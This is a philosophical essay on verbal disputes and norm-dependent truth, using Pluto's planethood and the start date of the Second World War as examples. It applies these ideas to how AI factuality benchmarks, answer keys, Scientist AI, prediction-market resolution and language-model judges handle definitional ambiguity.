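Chalmers offers a test that needs no list of definitions. He calls a dispute about a sentence verbal if the parties disagree about what some word in it means and the dispute arises wholly from that. The classic example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. The dispute is over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside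 it and behind it, because the squirrel faces him all the time.

James could resolve this by giving two definitions, but people often can't define the words they are arguing about. Chalmers therefore proposes to ban the word and see what is left:

1. Forbid both parties to use the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without that word about which they still disagree, where this disagreement is part of the original one.
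3. If there is such a sentence, and the disagreement about it is not just verbal, the original dispute was at least partly about something other than the word. If there is none, it was probably verbal.

Chalmers contrasts the question of whether Pluto is a planet with the question of whether O. J. Simpson, whom a jury acquitted of killing his ex-wife, was a murderer. Astronomers who agree about Pluto's size, orbit and composition may have nothing left to dispute once they stop using the word "planet", but people who stop using the word "murderer" can still disagree about whether Simpson attacked his ex-wife with a knife.

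The result depends on who is arguing. Two astronomers in the 1930s could have disagreed about Pluto's status because one thought it was as massive as the Earth and the other thought it was tiny. They would still have disagreed without the word "planet". The dispute about when the Second World War started is mixed. The historians agree on when each battle took place, but without the war's name they might still disagree about how far the seizure of Manchuria led to the attack on Pearl Harbor.

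On Chalmers's account, the test takes judgement. One has to recognise whether the remaining disagreement is itself verbal, and may have to ban several more words to find out. The test can also fail when a language has no other words for the disagreement. If "good" were the only moral word in English, people who disagreed morally couldn't say so once it was banned, but they would still disagree. Chalmers thinks this happens in English only with words for especially basic concepts. "Planet" is surely not one of them, but "deserves" might be close to one, so the test is less reliable for "Pluto deserves to be a planet".

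Even with the word "planet" banned, astronomers might still disagree about whether scientists should use their terms in whatever way most helps research or respect tradition. Chalmers sets such disagreements aside because resolving them would answer the question about Pluto only by deciding how to use "planet". This is reasonable if the aim is to learn about Pluto, but less helpful to people who have to agree on a word.

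### Whether somebody has to be wrong

Another test is whether a disagreement has to involve a mistake. In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), the philosopher Crispin Wright proposed that a subject has one mark of objectivity if we can know in advance that any disagreement about it involves somebody falling short, for instance by relying on poor evidence or reasoning badly. If two teams report different radii for Pluto, at least one has a faulty instrument, a bad assumption or too little data. But if Ann finds liquorice delicious and Bill finds it disgusting, neither has necessarily missed anything.

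Suppose Ann says that liquorice is delicious and Bill says that it isn't. Philosophers call this kind of disagreement faultless, meaning that neither person is mistaken, but it is hard to explain how that is possible. If Ann's statement is true, Bill believes something false, and if it is not true, Ann does, so one of them seems to be mistaken. We could interpret Ann as saying only that liquorice is delicious to her, but then Bill has not contradicted her. Or we could say that her statement is true for her and false for him. Allan takes this view of the claim that anchovies improve any pizza. It allows Ann and Bill to disagree without either being mistaken, but it requires truth to vary with the person judging.

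Wright's test has limits even if we can explain faultless disagreement. It exempts disagreements that result from vagueness, so if astronomers disagree about Pluto because "planet" is vague, we can't use it to determine whether the subject is objective. The test also settles little about values, because moral philosophers dispute whether a person who sees nothing wrong with cruelty has failed to notice something.

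People can also be wrong about things that are entirely a matter of norms. A tourist who thinks that Australians drive on the right is mistaken. So is a pupil who calls Pluto a planet, if he means by "planet" whatever astronomers mean by it and has never heard of the IAU's vote. Chalmers would still classify an argument between this pupil and a teacher as verbal, because it would end as soon as they agreed on how astronomers use the word. So the fact that someone can be wrong about something does not show that it is independent of norms.

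### Arguing about how to use a word

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that many verbal disputes are worth having, though calling a dispute verbal often suggests that people should stop. In one of their examples, Oscar and Callie have both tasted the chili they are cooking for a party. Oscar says that it is spicy, and Callie says that it isn't spicy at all. They agree about the taste, and there is no established standard of spiciness to consult. They are negotiating what the standard should be, and the result affects what they will do next, because cooks who call a dish spicy usually stop adding spice.

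Plunkett and Sundell call this metalinguistic negotiation, in which people use a word in a certain way to argue that others should use it that way too. It differs from a disagreement about how people already use the word. For example, if a visitor asks what counts as tall in some country and two local people give different answers, one of them may just be misinformed.

Negotiation can also concern what a word means more generally. Ludlow once heard callers to a sports radio programme argue about whether Secretariat, a racehorse, belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. They knew how fast the horse had run and which races it had won. Plunkett and Sundell suggest that each caller may have said something true, given what that caller meant by "athlete", but that they still really disagreed, because one wanted the word to include horses and the other did not. They put the dispute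 about Pluto in the same group. The idea could also explain the case of Ann and Bill. Plunkett and Sundell argue in *Metalinguistic Negotiation* that it undermines important arguments for making truth relative to the person judging, since two people can disagree about how to use "delicious" without either saying anything false.

Ludlow uses Pluto to study how people argue for one meaning over another. In February 2000, the Hayden Planetarium opened a display that grouped Pluto with the icy bodies of the Kuiper Belt instead of with the planets. The New York Times objected in 2001 that the museum had demoted Pluto on its own authority. In 2002 the newspaper changed its mind, because astronomers expected to find up to ten more bodies of Pluto's size and schools would have had to teach them all as planets. The newspaper had a reason to change its position even though it and the planetarium were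 not disputing any measurement.

Ludlow assesses the reasons people gave. He thinks a good definition should keep most of the standard examples, follow the properties that matter to science and avoid disrupting the rest of the classification. He rejects other reasons, including the astronomer Michael Brown's appeal to culture. If astronomers went back to a word that is thousands of years old, Ludlow argues, they would have to call the Sun and the Moon planets again and stop calling the Earth one. This overlooks that someone who appeals to culture can mean the culture of people alive now, most of whom learned nine planets at school. Still, this is an argument about which reasons are good, and people can make progress with it in a way that Ann and Bill probably can't. It needn't produce a single answer, and Ludlow quotes the astronomer Michael A'Hearn, who accepted a "dual classification" for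 Pluto.

The choice of definition matters more for a word like "torture". Under the United Nations definition, torture includes inflicting severe suffering to get information. The United States Justice Department once used a definition that required pain as severe as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent damage to the body. Two officials could agree on exactly what waterboarding does to a prisoner and still disagree about whether it is torture. Plunkett and Sundell think the officials mean different things by the word, but that there is a substantive question about which definition is better for moral and legal purposes.

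This example also shows where the theory is weakest. Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. If the official who defends waterboarding agreed to call it torture but kept ordering it, the other official would have won the argument about the word but would be just as angry. Plunkett and Sundell can answer that the dispute is about the word even though the motive for having it lies elsewhere, as when a couple argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to buy a car. But the official who objects to waterboarding would probably say that the dispute was about the treatment of prisoners all along. By contrast, most supporters of Pluto would have everything they wanted if the IAU voted to call it a planet again.

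### From "no sharp line" to "no real difference"

Allan concludes from cases like these that truth "does not exist independent of human beings" and that a community can contain "alternative truths" that contradict each other. Among Allan's many examples are that "France is hexagonal" is only roughly true, that a tomato is a fruit to a botanist and a vegetable to most other people, and that tastes in pizza differ.

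The examples don't support this. "France is hexagonal" loosely describes a border that would have the same shape if nobody described it. The botanist and the cook use different definitions, so they aren't contradicting each other. Allan also applies the idea to the 2020 American presidential election, describing Donald Trump's victory as the reality for people who believe in it. But those people are not using "won" in an unusual way. Joe Biden received 306 votes to Trump's 232 in the Electoral College, which decides the election, and about seven million more votes from the public. "Biden won" is therefore true whether winning means getting more electoral votes or more popular votes. People who deny it have a false belief about how officials counted the votes, and changing the definition of "won" doesn't make that belief true. Allan agrees that Biden won, but only as part of what he calls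 a mental model. Yet he predicts that many scholars will reject his argument and adds, "Nonetheless, I am right," which seems to be a claim about more than his own outlook.

The step from "no sharp line" to "no real difference" has the same form as the argument about childhood. A long series of statements could start with Pluto's radius and end with what Pluto deserves, with each statement so similar to the next that no one would draw a line between them. It wouldn't follow that the first and last are the same in kind, since the same reasoning would make a hundred-year-old a child. That reasoning fails on all three accounts of vagueness. If Williamson is right, the series crosses a line that we can't locate. If truth comes in degrees, the small differences add up. On Fine's theory, every admissible way of making the statements precise puts the line somewhere, although not always in the same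 place.

Most useful distinctions have unclear cases in the middle. No one can say exactly when twilight begins, but this is no reason to doubt that noon differs from midnight. An exact line also doesn't show that a difference is large. In many countries, a person legally becomes an adult on their eighteenth birthday, even though hardly anyone changes much overnight.

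## Checking AI outputs only where the question is strictly factual

Someone who has to mark thousands of statements right or wrong can avoid unclear cases by asking only strictly factual questions, which leave nothing open about definitions or values. Developers of AI language models often try to do this. They train and test a model against a set of answers they treat as correct, and usually have another program do the marking.

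During training, developers adjust the model so that its answers match the answer key more often, so the model also learns the key's mistakes. During testing, they mark correct answers wrong wherever the key is wrong. If 3% of the key is wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 97%, while a model that had memorised the key would score 100%.

An answer key that relies on a disputed definition causes problems even if nobody would call its answer an error. Suppose the key gives "no" for "Is Pluto a planet?" Training on that answer teaches the model to apply the IAU's definition without saying so, and testing against it marks the geologists' answer, "yes", wrong. Leaving the question out avoids both problems.

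### Questions with one indisputable answer

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions for testing OpenAI's models and others. Its question writers had to make sure each question had a "single, indisputable answer" that would not change over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right. A writer had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched.

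As a final check, a third person answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and the marking program counted 56 of the answers as wrong. The researchers attributed 15 of these to mistakes by the program and 13 to mistakes by the person. The other 28 came from faults in the questions or the key, so they estimated the error rate at about 3%. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. For others, good sources disagreed, as they do about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. One question assumed that an exhibition had shown John Lennon's Rolls-Royce in a single year, but it was shown in two. Only the ambiguous questions left a definition open, whereas more careful research could settle Nixon's retirement date without anyone choosing what "retired" means.

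Agreement between two people tests for consensus, though, and they can agree because they share a norm. Two people today would probably both answer "no" to "Is Pluto a planet?" and could cite reputable websites in support. If both had gone to school in the West, they would also agree that the Second World War began in 1939. SimpleQA's question writers could use a question only if at least one of four model answers to it was wrong, so these questions might be too easy to include, but the matching test would not exclude them.

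In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions. Most of the questions they removed had nothing wrong with their answers.

| Reason for removing questions | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Another question used the same source | 1,231 | 3,095 |
| Another question was very similar | 431 | 2,664 |
| The source's publisher restricts how AI companies use its site | 809 | 1,855 |
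| Too many questions had the same topic or type of answer | 637 | 1,218 |
| The question was ambiguous or its sources conflicted | 145 | 1,073 |
| All the leading models answered correctly | 73 | 1,000 |

The original set had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, which explains some of the repetition. The 145 ambiguous or conflicting questions are more surprising. They make up 12% of the 1,218 questions that reached that stage, four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated. Part of the reason may be that Haas and colleagues had favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong. When the answer key is faulty, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, so favouring questions that models fail also brings in more questions with faulty keys.

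Removing these questions raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0 to 56.5. The researchers then replaced exact numerical answers with acceptable ranges, and the score on the same questions rose to 58.4. Almost two points therefore depended on a convention about how close an answer has to be.

Developers still use the set, and *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of models, lists it among the tests of factual knowledge. Other researchers rely heavily on Wikipedia to decide what counts as correct. For one part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), they kept only questions whose answers a Wikipedia page supported, and three people checked each one.

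*ListQA* (2026) extends the approach to questions whose answer is a list. The best of 34 models scored below 37% from memory, and giving models the relevant source text raised scores by 34 to 65 points. These questions again depend on definitions, because a list is complete only relative to a rule about what belongs on it. A complete list of planets has eight entries or about 110, depending on how "planet" is defined. The researchers checked the completeness of each answer against a single Wikipedia table, so they applied whatever rule the table's editors had followed.

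### Recording who said what

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes separating facts from claims before training starts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called Scientist AI. Its main component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a 0.05 probability of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

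The designers want a system that estimates what is true without imitating what people say, because they fear that a model trained to imitate human writing will also imitate human aims and flattery. They would therefore sort the training data into records of two kinds:

- A *factual observation* records a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement.
- A *communication act* records that a particular source said something, along with when and where.

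Anything that does not clearly belong among the factual observations is recorded as a communication act. For example, the Flat Earth Society has stated that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The claim is false, but the record that the society made it is true. This also works for sentences that can't be true or false. "Hello!" becomes a record that somebody said hello, and "Red is the best color" a record of somebody's preference.

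Contested claims enter the training data as records of what people said. Philosophers dispute whether "torture is wrong" can be true, but they can all agree that a certain person said it. Including the sentence in the data therefore doesn't settle the dispute.

If the system learned only from records of who said what, it might learn only to predict what people say next. Bengio and colleagues prevent this by also using the factual form for hypotheses, whose truth nobody has observed directly. For each record of a source asserting *x*, the system must include "*x* is true" as a possible explanation, and the Predictor must assign it a probability.

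A small example shows how this could work. Suppose a flood in a certain town has a probability of 0.05 before any reports come in. The local newspaper would report a flood with probability 0.9 if there was one, and with probability 0.01 if there wasn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds after one report are

(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.9 / 0.01) ≈ 4.7,

which is a probability of about 0.83. A second newspaper that is equally reliable and did its own reporting would raise it to 0.998, but one that merely copied the first would leave it at 0.83. This is why the records need to include sources and dates. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to win out as explanations, because one flood can explain many reports, but they treat this as an assumption for experiments to test.

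Their accuracy argument is that, with enough computation, the Predictor's probabilities should approach those that the data and its starting assumptions support, but these can still be wrong if the data are poor. They limit the guarantees to "determinate claims only", and say that the system might not find moral truths even if there are any. They specify what the sorting has to achieve but don't provide a finished method for it.

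### Pluto and the war as probabilities

In this design, a valid statement describes a determinate property of the world. "Pluto is a planet" is phrased like one, but it doesn't describe a determinate property until somebody chooses a definition of "planet". A program that grouped it with "Red is the best color" would record only who said it, while a program that grouped it with the statement about the flood would also require a probability that Pluto is a planet.

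The flood model fits Pluto badly. Textbooks listed Pluto as a planet for decades and then largely stopped after 2006. If "Pluto is a planet" were one unchanging fact behind all these books, either the old ones or the new ones would be mistaken. A much better explanation is that Pluto stayed the same and astronomers changed the definition. A Predictor that found this explanation would have to calculate the probability of "Pluto is a planet" by adding up, over every definition *D*,

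P(the speaker means *D*) × P(Pluto meets *D*).

Astronomers know Pluto well enough that the probability of it meeting any one of the main definitions of "planet" is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the speaker means the IAU's definition with probability 0.80, the geophysical one with probability 0.15, and the historical list of nine with probability 0.05. Pluto meets the last two, so the total probability that it is a planet in the speaker's sense is 0.20. This number looks like a 20% chance of rain, but almost all of the uncertainty is about which definition the speaker means.

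Nobody could check the Predictor's probability that Pluto is a planet the way they check a weather forecast. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 20% of the days given a 20% chance, and people can observe whether it rained, but no observation of Pluto will settle whether it is a planet. However, the Predictor takes a context along with each statement, so a user could include a definition of "planet" there. With the IAU's definition, the probability should fall almost to zero.

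"The Second World War began in 1939" works much the same way, except that new documents about what caused the later fighting could also affect the answer. A single number would therefore combine uncertainty about history with uncertainty about how the speaker groups events.

| Statement | What a probability would mainly express |
|---|---|
| Pluto's mean radius is more than 1,185 km | Uncertainty about Pluto |
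| Pluto is a planet | Uncertainty about which definition the speaker means |
| Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939 | Uncertainty about the records, which is tiny |
| The Second World War began in 1939 | Uncertainty about which conflicts the speaker counts, and partly about what caused what |
| A certain textbook says that the war began in 1939 | Uncertainty about what the book says |

Declarations of war are a special case because the communication act helps create the fact it states. When Congress declared war on Japan, its words put the United States legally at war, at least if it wasn't already, whereas a newspaper's report of a flood is only evidence of the flood. The Predictor would have to learn that a declaration of war is partly a cause of the fact, not just an effect of it. The design seems able to allow for this, since its models of the world can treat an utterance as a cause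 of later events.

### Fixing the definition in advance

Even the question about rain in Montreal leaves open, for example, whether a few drops at the airport count. Professional forecasters deal with this by writing resolution criteria, which state in advance what will count as "yes" and which source they will use to decide. They could replace "Is Pluto a planet?" with "Will the IAU's website list Pluto among the planets on 31 December 2027?"

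Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI agents to write such questions in bulk. The agents drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts and added exact criteria to each. Other agents then rated every question for quality, for ambiguity and for whether a program could find the answer later. Keeping only the questions with the top rating on all three and removing duplicates left 1,499, about 11% of the drafts. The filters also removed dull questions, so the other 89% were not all ambiguous.

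In January 2026, after the events in question, three AI agents looked up each answer, and a fourth joined in on the 131 questions where they disagreed. A human forecaster checked a random 100 and found four mistakes. Two answers were wrong, and two questions should have been cancelled because they had no proper answer. The human would have cancelled three questions in all. From these counts, the researchers estimated that about 3.9% of the questions need cancelling and that the agents get about 4.9% of the results wrong. The estimates are slightly above 3% and 4% because the method in effect adds one good case and one bad case to the sample, giving 4/102 and 5/102.

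They compare the 3.9% with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting website where people write the questions. But with only 100 questions checked, the true figure could plausibly be from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the agents may be no better than the people.

Three questions were cancelled, one because a United States government shutdown had stopped data collection and two because the sources named in the criteria did not publish the figure. None was cancelled over a disputed word. This is good evidence that writing out the criteria works, but only one person checked the answers, so there was no second checker to disagree about the wording. Outside forecasters who rated 149 of the questions rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

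### When the written terms run out

People argue harder about criteria when they have money at stake. On Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, anyone who thinks a proposed result is wrong can dispute it by putting down a deposit. If the dispute continues, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on the result.

In 2025 Polymarket users bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that the terms required a photograph or video of him in a suit between 22 May and 30 June, and that a "consensus of credible reporting" would decide the outcome. Zelensky then went to a NATO summit in a black jacket, matching trousers and a collared shirt. The BBC and Reuters called the outfit a suit. But Polymarket said on 1 July that credible reporting had not confirmed that he wore a suit, according to Protos' *Polymarket’s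 $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today*.

The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the market on whether Zelensky had worn a suit first resolved to "yes" and then, after a dispute, to "no". *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that more than $200 million was traded in the market. Columbia Journalism Review quotes Vanessa Friedman, the chief fashion critic of the New York Times, on the debate over whether he had worn a suit or a "suit-like jacket-and-slacks combination".

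Anyone could see the clothes in photographs, so nobody needed more information about them. DL News quotes a UMA community member who argued on Discord that the question was whether the media thought it was a suit, not whether the voters did. This is a fair reading, and it makes "yes" the more natural result. But the terms left "consensus" and "credible" undefined, as well as "suit". It was unclear how many news organisations made a consensus, or whether a passing mention of "a black suit" counted as confirmation. The voters also had a precedent, because in May they had decided that a similar outfit was not a suit.

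The bet's rules could have listed five news organisations and required three of them to use the word "suit". That would have left much less to argue about, but the outcome would then have depended on copy editors' choice of words rather than on what Zelensky wore.

A definition can also fail because of a word that looks precise. In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled because its terms required a "permanent" peace and the parties had reached an interim agreement (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Even a full treaty would have left some doubt, since whether a peace is permanent depends on what happens afterwards. In January, traders had argued about whether an American raid to capture Venezuela's president was an invasion. Quartz reports that Polymarket said it was not, because the contract required an offensive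 intended to establish control over part of the country. Some users accused the company of changing the meaning of the bet after the raid.

Disputes are rare. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposed results on Polymarket, or about 1%. This rate doesn't measure how many questions have unclear terms, because people also dispute results that were proposed too early, and they may let an unclear one pass to avoid risking a deposit. Nechepurenko also found that market creators had issued 1,549 clarifications, mostly after the question was in place but before anyone had proposed a result. So people who fix a definition in advance often have to add to it later.

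It would help to know beforehand which terms will fail. Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had ended in dispute, and asked them to predict which. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that disputes arise mainly from events and conflicting reports rather than from unclear rules. But the models may have been poor at noticing unclear rules, which can be hard to spot in advance. For example, "suit" would have seemed clear enough to most people before Zelensky wore that jacket.

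### Which questions are lost and which norms remain

Keeping only strictly factual questions helps make the answer key reliable, but it excludes much of what people want to know. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people ask an AI fact-checker many more questions that evidence can't yet settle than a standard test set contains. Wei and colleagues also leave open whether a model that gives correct short answers will write accurate long ones. A program might be able to check dozens of dates on a page about the causes of a war but not the page's judgement about who was responsible, which may be what the reader cares about most.

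Developers can make some of these questions strictly factual by rewriting them. For example, they can replace "How many people are extremely poor?" with a question about how many live on less than $3.00 a day. They can also keep statements that are true on every admissible definition, such as "Jupiter is a planet". Rewriting other questions leaves out what people disagree about. Someone could ask separately whether waterboarding is torture under the United Nations definition and under the one the Justice Department once used, and an answer key could include both answers. But those answers wouldn't help officials who disagree about which definition the law should use.

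People still ask the questions that a strictly factual test leaves out. A model with an excellent record on birth dates may still describe Pluto's status as a simple matter of fact, and its SimpleQA score would not reveal this. Nor would the score reveal the opposite mistake, such as describing the result of an election as a matter of perspective.

Even the remaining questions depend on norms. One question in SimpleQA Verified asks for the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. The answer key gives 33.7738 degrees and accepts anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022, a band about 4.7 km wide. The city's position is an objective fact, but the number depends on the convention of measuring longitude from Greenwich. French maps once measured it from Paris, which would make the number about 31.4. A city also covers an area, so someone must choose which point in it to measure. These norms do little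 harm, because nearly everyone who asks for a longitude today wants it measured from Greenwich and doesn't mind which street it refers to.

Norms about sources may matter more. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), an audit of tests for language models, uses the example of a SimpleQA question about the year the Colombian municipality of Sonsón was founded. The question suits the test because an official date exists in writing. A community that passes on its history by word of mouth may know just as much about its origins, but SimpleQA's writers had to link to a web page for every answer. The audit claims only that some kinds of knowledge fit SimpleQA's rules better, not that the test systematically excludes oral history. In *ListQA*, 78% of the questions concern the United States, which affects what a high score means, though not whether any answer is true.

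Developers also make a value judgement when they decide how to score a model that declines to answer. Wei and colleagues describe a rule that gives one point for a correct answer, none for declining and minus *p* points for a wrong answer. If *p* = 9, the same calculation as for accepting a hypothesis shows that a model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. Wei and colleagues call the choice of penalty "somewhat arbitrary", but developers can have good reasons for it. A wrong dose on a hospital ward is worse than a wrong answer in a pub quiz, so the same model could deserve different scores for the same answers depending on where it is used.

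Scientist AI needs a similar judgement before it releases a prediction. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the probability at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that telling the user would lead to harm, so the system withholds the answer. The Predictor can estimate both probabilities without valuing anything, but its designers have to decide which outcomes count as harm and how much extra risk is too much.

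## Checking AI outputs that rest on shared norms

A checker can keep the question "Is Pluto a planet?" rather than leave it out, by naming the norm under which an answer counts as right. "No" is correct under the IAU's definition and wrong under the geophysical one, and an astronomer can confirm both verdicts. It is harder to decide which norm to apply when neither the question nor the answer names one.

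### A standard for careless falsehoods

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard for everything an AI system states, not just its answers to test questions. Under this standard, systems should avoid "negligent suspected-falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Suppose a system that sells hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only UVB. The claim is negligent if almost all similar systems would have described the hats more accurately or admitted that they didn't know.

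The standard applies to what a system states, not what it believes. Evans and colleagues doubted that anyone could check the beliefs of an arbitrary AI system. They also worried that a rule against insincere statements would give a system an incentive to believe convenient falsehoods.

One proposal would have certifiers test AI systems before release and adjudicators rule on statements that people challenge afterwards. Many rulings would be provisional, so that a mistaken one would not permanently deter systems from saying something true.

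Some statements have more than one reading. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest but false if it means largest by volume. Evans and colleagues suggest giving each reading an accuracy score between 0 and 1, weighting it by how likely listeners are to understand the statement that way, and adding up the results. If 90% of listeners think of height and the rest think of volume, the statement scores

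0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

Scientist AI's Predictor would need a similar sum for "Pluto is a planet", but with each reading weighted by how likely the speaker is to mean it. Weighting by listeners makes sense for a standard meant to stop people from being misled. It also makes the score depend on the audience, so "Pluto is a planet" would score much higher at a conference of planetary geologists than in a primary school. Neither that score nor the Predictor's probability shows whether the doubt is about the world or the wording, so a checker who wants to know has to keep the readings separate.

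Parts of this plan now exist. In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues suggested separating the tasks of interpreting and evaluating a statement so that programs could take over each one. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a program that does the interpreting. The United States government now requires truthfulness from the language models it buys. But the Office of Management and Budget's memo telling agencies how to apply the rule, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), does not cite *Truthful AI*.

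### Four checks on one date

Suppose someone asks an AI system when the Second World War began, and it answers "1939". A checker could ask four questions about this answer:

1. Which norm does it assume?
2. Is it right under that norm?
3. Does the norm suit the person who asked?
4. Should the answer mention rival norms?

The answer rests on the conventional Western grouping of events, in which the war starts with the German invasion of Poland. The checker has to infer this because the answer gives only a year, and the year would be the same if the system had dated the war from the British and French declarations of war two days later.

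Under that norm the answer is right, and anyone can confirm it from records of the invasion. An answer can still be wrong after a norm is named. "1938" matches none of the eight starting dates that people have proposed, and "1939, when Germany invaded France" misstates an event, which is an error however the battles are grouped.

The conventional 1939 start date for World War II suits a pupil revising for an exam in Warsaw or London. An archivist deciding whether an American soldier discharged in November 1941 served during "World War II" for the purposes of a benefit needs the dates in the law on that benefit. A student writing about Japan's conquests may need 1937 or 1931.

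A reasonable rule is to mention a rival norm if the asker may be relying on it or if it would change what they do next. Someone comparing how countries teach the Second World War needs Overy's case for dating its start to 1931, while someone filling in a crossword doesn't. Often a phrase such as "by the usual Western dating" is enough, because it names the norm and lets a historian who prefers 1937 accept the statement as true.

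Checkers can mark the first two questions right or wrong, much as they would a strict question of fact. The other two require a judgement about the asker, and careful checkers may disagree about them. A developer could therefore score the two pairs separately, so that a system does not lose marks for accuracy because someone wanted a longer answer.

The same checks apply to an imaginary answer key from 2005 that gives the number of planets as nine. The key relies on the list found in most textbooks at the time. Nine is correct by that list, and the list suits nearly everyone who would have asked. The discovery of Eris, announced that July, was a reason to mention that the list was in dispute. After the IAU's vote in August 2006, anyone still using the key would have marked "eight" wrong, although the solar system had not changed. The entry "nine, by the list in general use in 2005" would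 still be true now.

An answer key should record the norm each answer rests on and the date of that norm, and someone has to review the entry when the norm changes. Evans and colleagues would judge negligence by the information available when a system made its statement. A system that said in 2005 that there are nine planets would pass, but one that says so today without explanation probably would not.

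### Language models as judges

Nobody can apply four checks by hand to millions of answers, so developers often have one language model judge another's. A model that judges norm-dependent statements has to notice that there are rival norms. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested how models handle questions on which people disagree. They took such questions from ten datasets, covering political controversies, social customs, unsolved problems and other subjects, and gave them to five models from 2023 and 2024 in several roles:

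- When answering, a model could take a side or call the question debatable.
- When comparing, it read two short answers, one for each side, and chose the better one or declared a tie.
- When scoring, it gave each answer a separate mark from 0 to 10, and equal marks counted as neutral.
- When judging a debate, it read three rounds of argument between two copies of a model and chose a winner or declared a tie.

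The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4o was neutral on four of the datasets.

| Questions | Answering | Comparing | Scoring | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political controversies | 94% | 18.3% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Customs of various countries | 79% | 13.7% | 43% | 68.5% |
| Unsolved problems | 79.8% | 1.6% | 17.9% | 27.4% |
| Which of two explanations fits a story | 26% | 2% | 38.7% | 19.5% |

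GPT-4o called almost every political question debatable when answering it, but usually picked a winner when comparing answers. With the same change of task, Claude 3.5 Haiku's neutrality on these questions fell from 90% to about 1%. Developers train other models on the preferences of such judges, so a model may learn to take one side if the judge consistently picks that side's answers, even on questions the judge would call debatable.

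These figures probably overstate how often the judges took a side on the question itself. The instructions told them to consider helpfulness, accuracy and depth, so a judge could prefer an answer just because it was better argued. When the researchers replaced the written answers with a bare "yes" and "no", GPT-4o gave both very low marks. When answers were marked separately, only identical marks counted as neutral, and the winner's mark was on average only about 1.1 points higher than the loser's. The design also partly explains why the answers were so neutral. In an early trial that didn't offer "debatable" as an option, GPT-4o often took a side.

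However, each judge declared ties in debates at about the same rate whichever models were debating, so the tendency to pick a winner seems to come from the judge and not from unusually persuasive arguments. On every dataset, all five models also declared fewer ties in comparisons than they gave neutral answers. Newer models may behave differently.

A tie isn't always the right verdict for statements that rest on shared norms, either. One question about customs is whether people exchanging gifts should use both hands or just the right one. The dataset collects customs by country, and the question has a correct answer once a country is specified. A good judge would notice that the country is missing rather than declare a tie.

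A judge of long answers also has to work out what each sentence claims. Metropolitansky and Larson's program, Claimify, uses a language model to do this in stages. It removes anything that evidence could not verify, sets aside any whole sentence with several possible readings that the context does not settle, and breaks the rest into claims that make sense on their own. The context settles a reading if a group of readers would probably agree on it.

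The researchers ran Claimify on 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot. It set aside 2.4% of sentences when it ran on DeepSeek-V3, 3.2% on GPT-4o and 5.4% on Mistral Large, so how many sentences seem hopelessly ambiguous depends on the model. Human labellers also had to learn where to draw a related line. Three people marked whether each sentence contained a factual claim, and they discussed their disagreements before the final labelling, which is how a small group forms a shared norm. Their agreement rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final labelling, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

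Claimify checks for unclear references, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows two readings. Whether "Pluto is a planet" is true depends on the definition of "planet", but the sentence has a clear subject and simple grammar, so Claimify could pass it on as an ordinary claim. A fact-checker would then mark it true or false by whichever definition its sources used.

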